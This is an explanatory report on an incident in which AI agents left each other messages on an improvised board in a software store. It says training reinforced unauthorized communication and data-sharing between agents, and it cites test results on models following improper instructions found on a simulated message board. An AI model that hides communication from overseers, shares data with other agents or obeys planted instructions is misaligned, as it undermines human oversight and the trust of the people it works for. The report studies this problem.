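Agents had been leaving each other messages in the software store since May, including during training. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the store on July 6. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had created a new board by July 8.

The new runs could not read the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that in rare cases the model had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. Training then reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI thinks this likely made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents in July. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

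Contact between agents seems most likely to have caused a lasting change in this part of the case, because training alters a model's weights. But no matched control was trained without such contact. OpenAI also thinks the behavior began as a side effect of training agents to collaborate through an approved tool, so the model might have created a board anyway. If OpenAI is right that training reinforced the behavior, erasing the messages did not remove the habit.

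OpenAI stopped training the research model and the models derived from it on July 25. It also said that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, was not involved in the incident. That statement does not settle whether similar contact during training affected Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents with a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. On difficult ExploitGym tasks, Sol speculated about other agents and whether it could contact them in 43% of sampled runs, compared with under 4% for Astra.

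These results suggest that the newer model is harder to recruit. They don't cover the communication OpenAI had noticed in internal testing between agents working for the same user in its coding software. The message-board test also didn't measure how agents would behave after leaving a group, because its agents started fresh and were responding to one they had just found.
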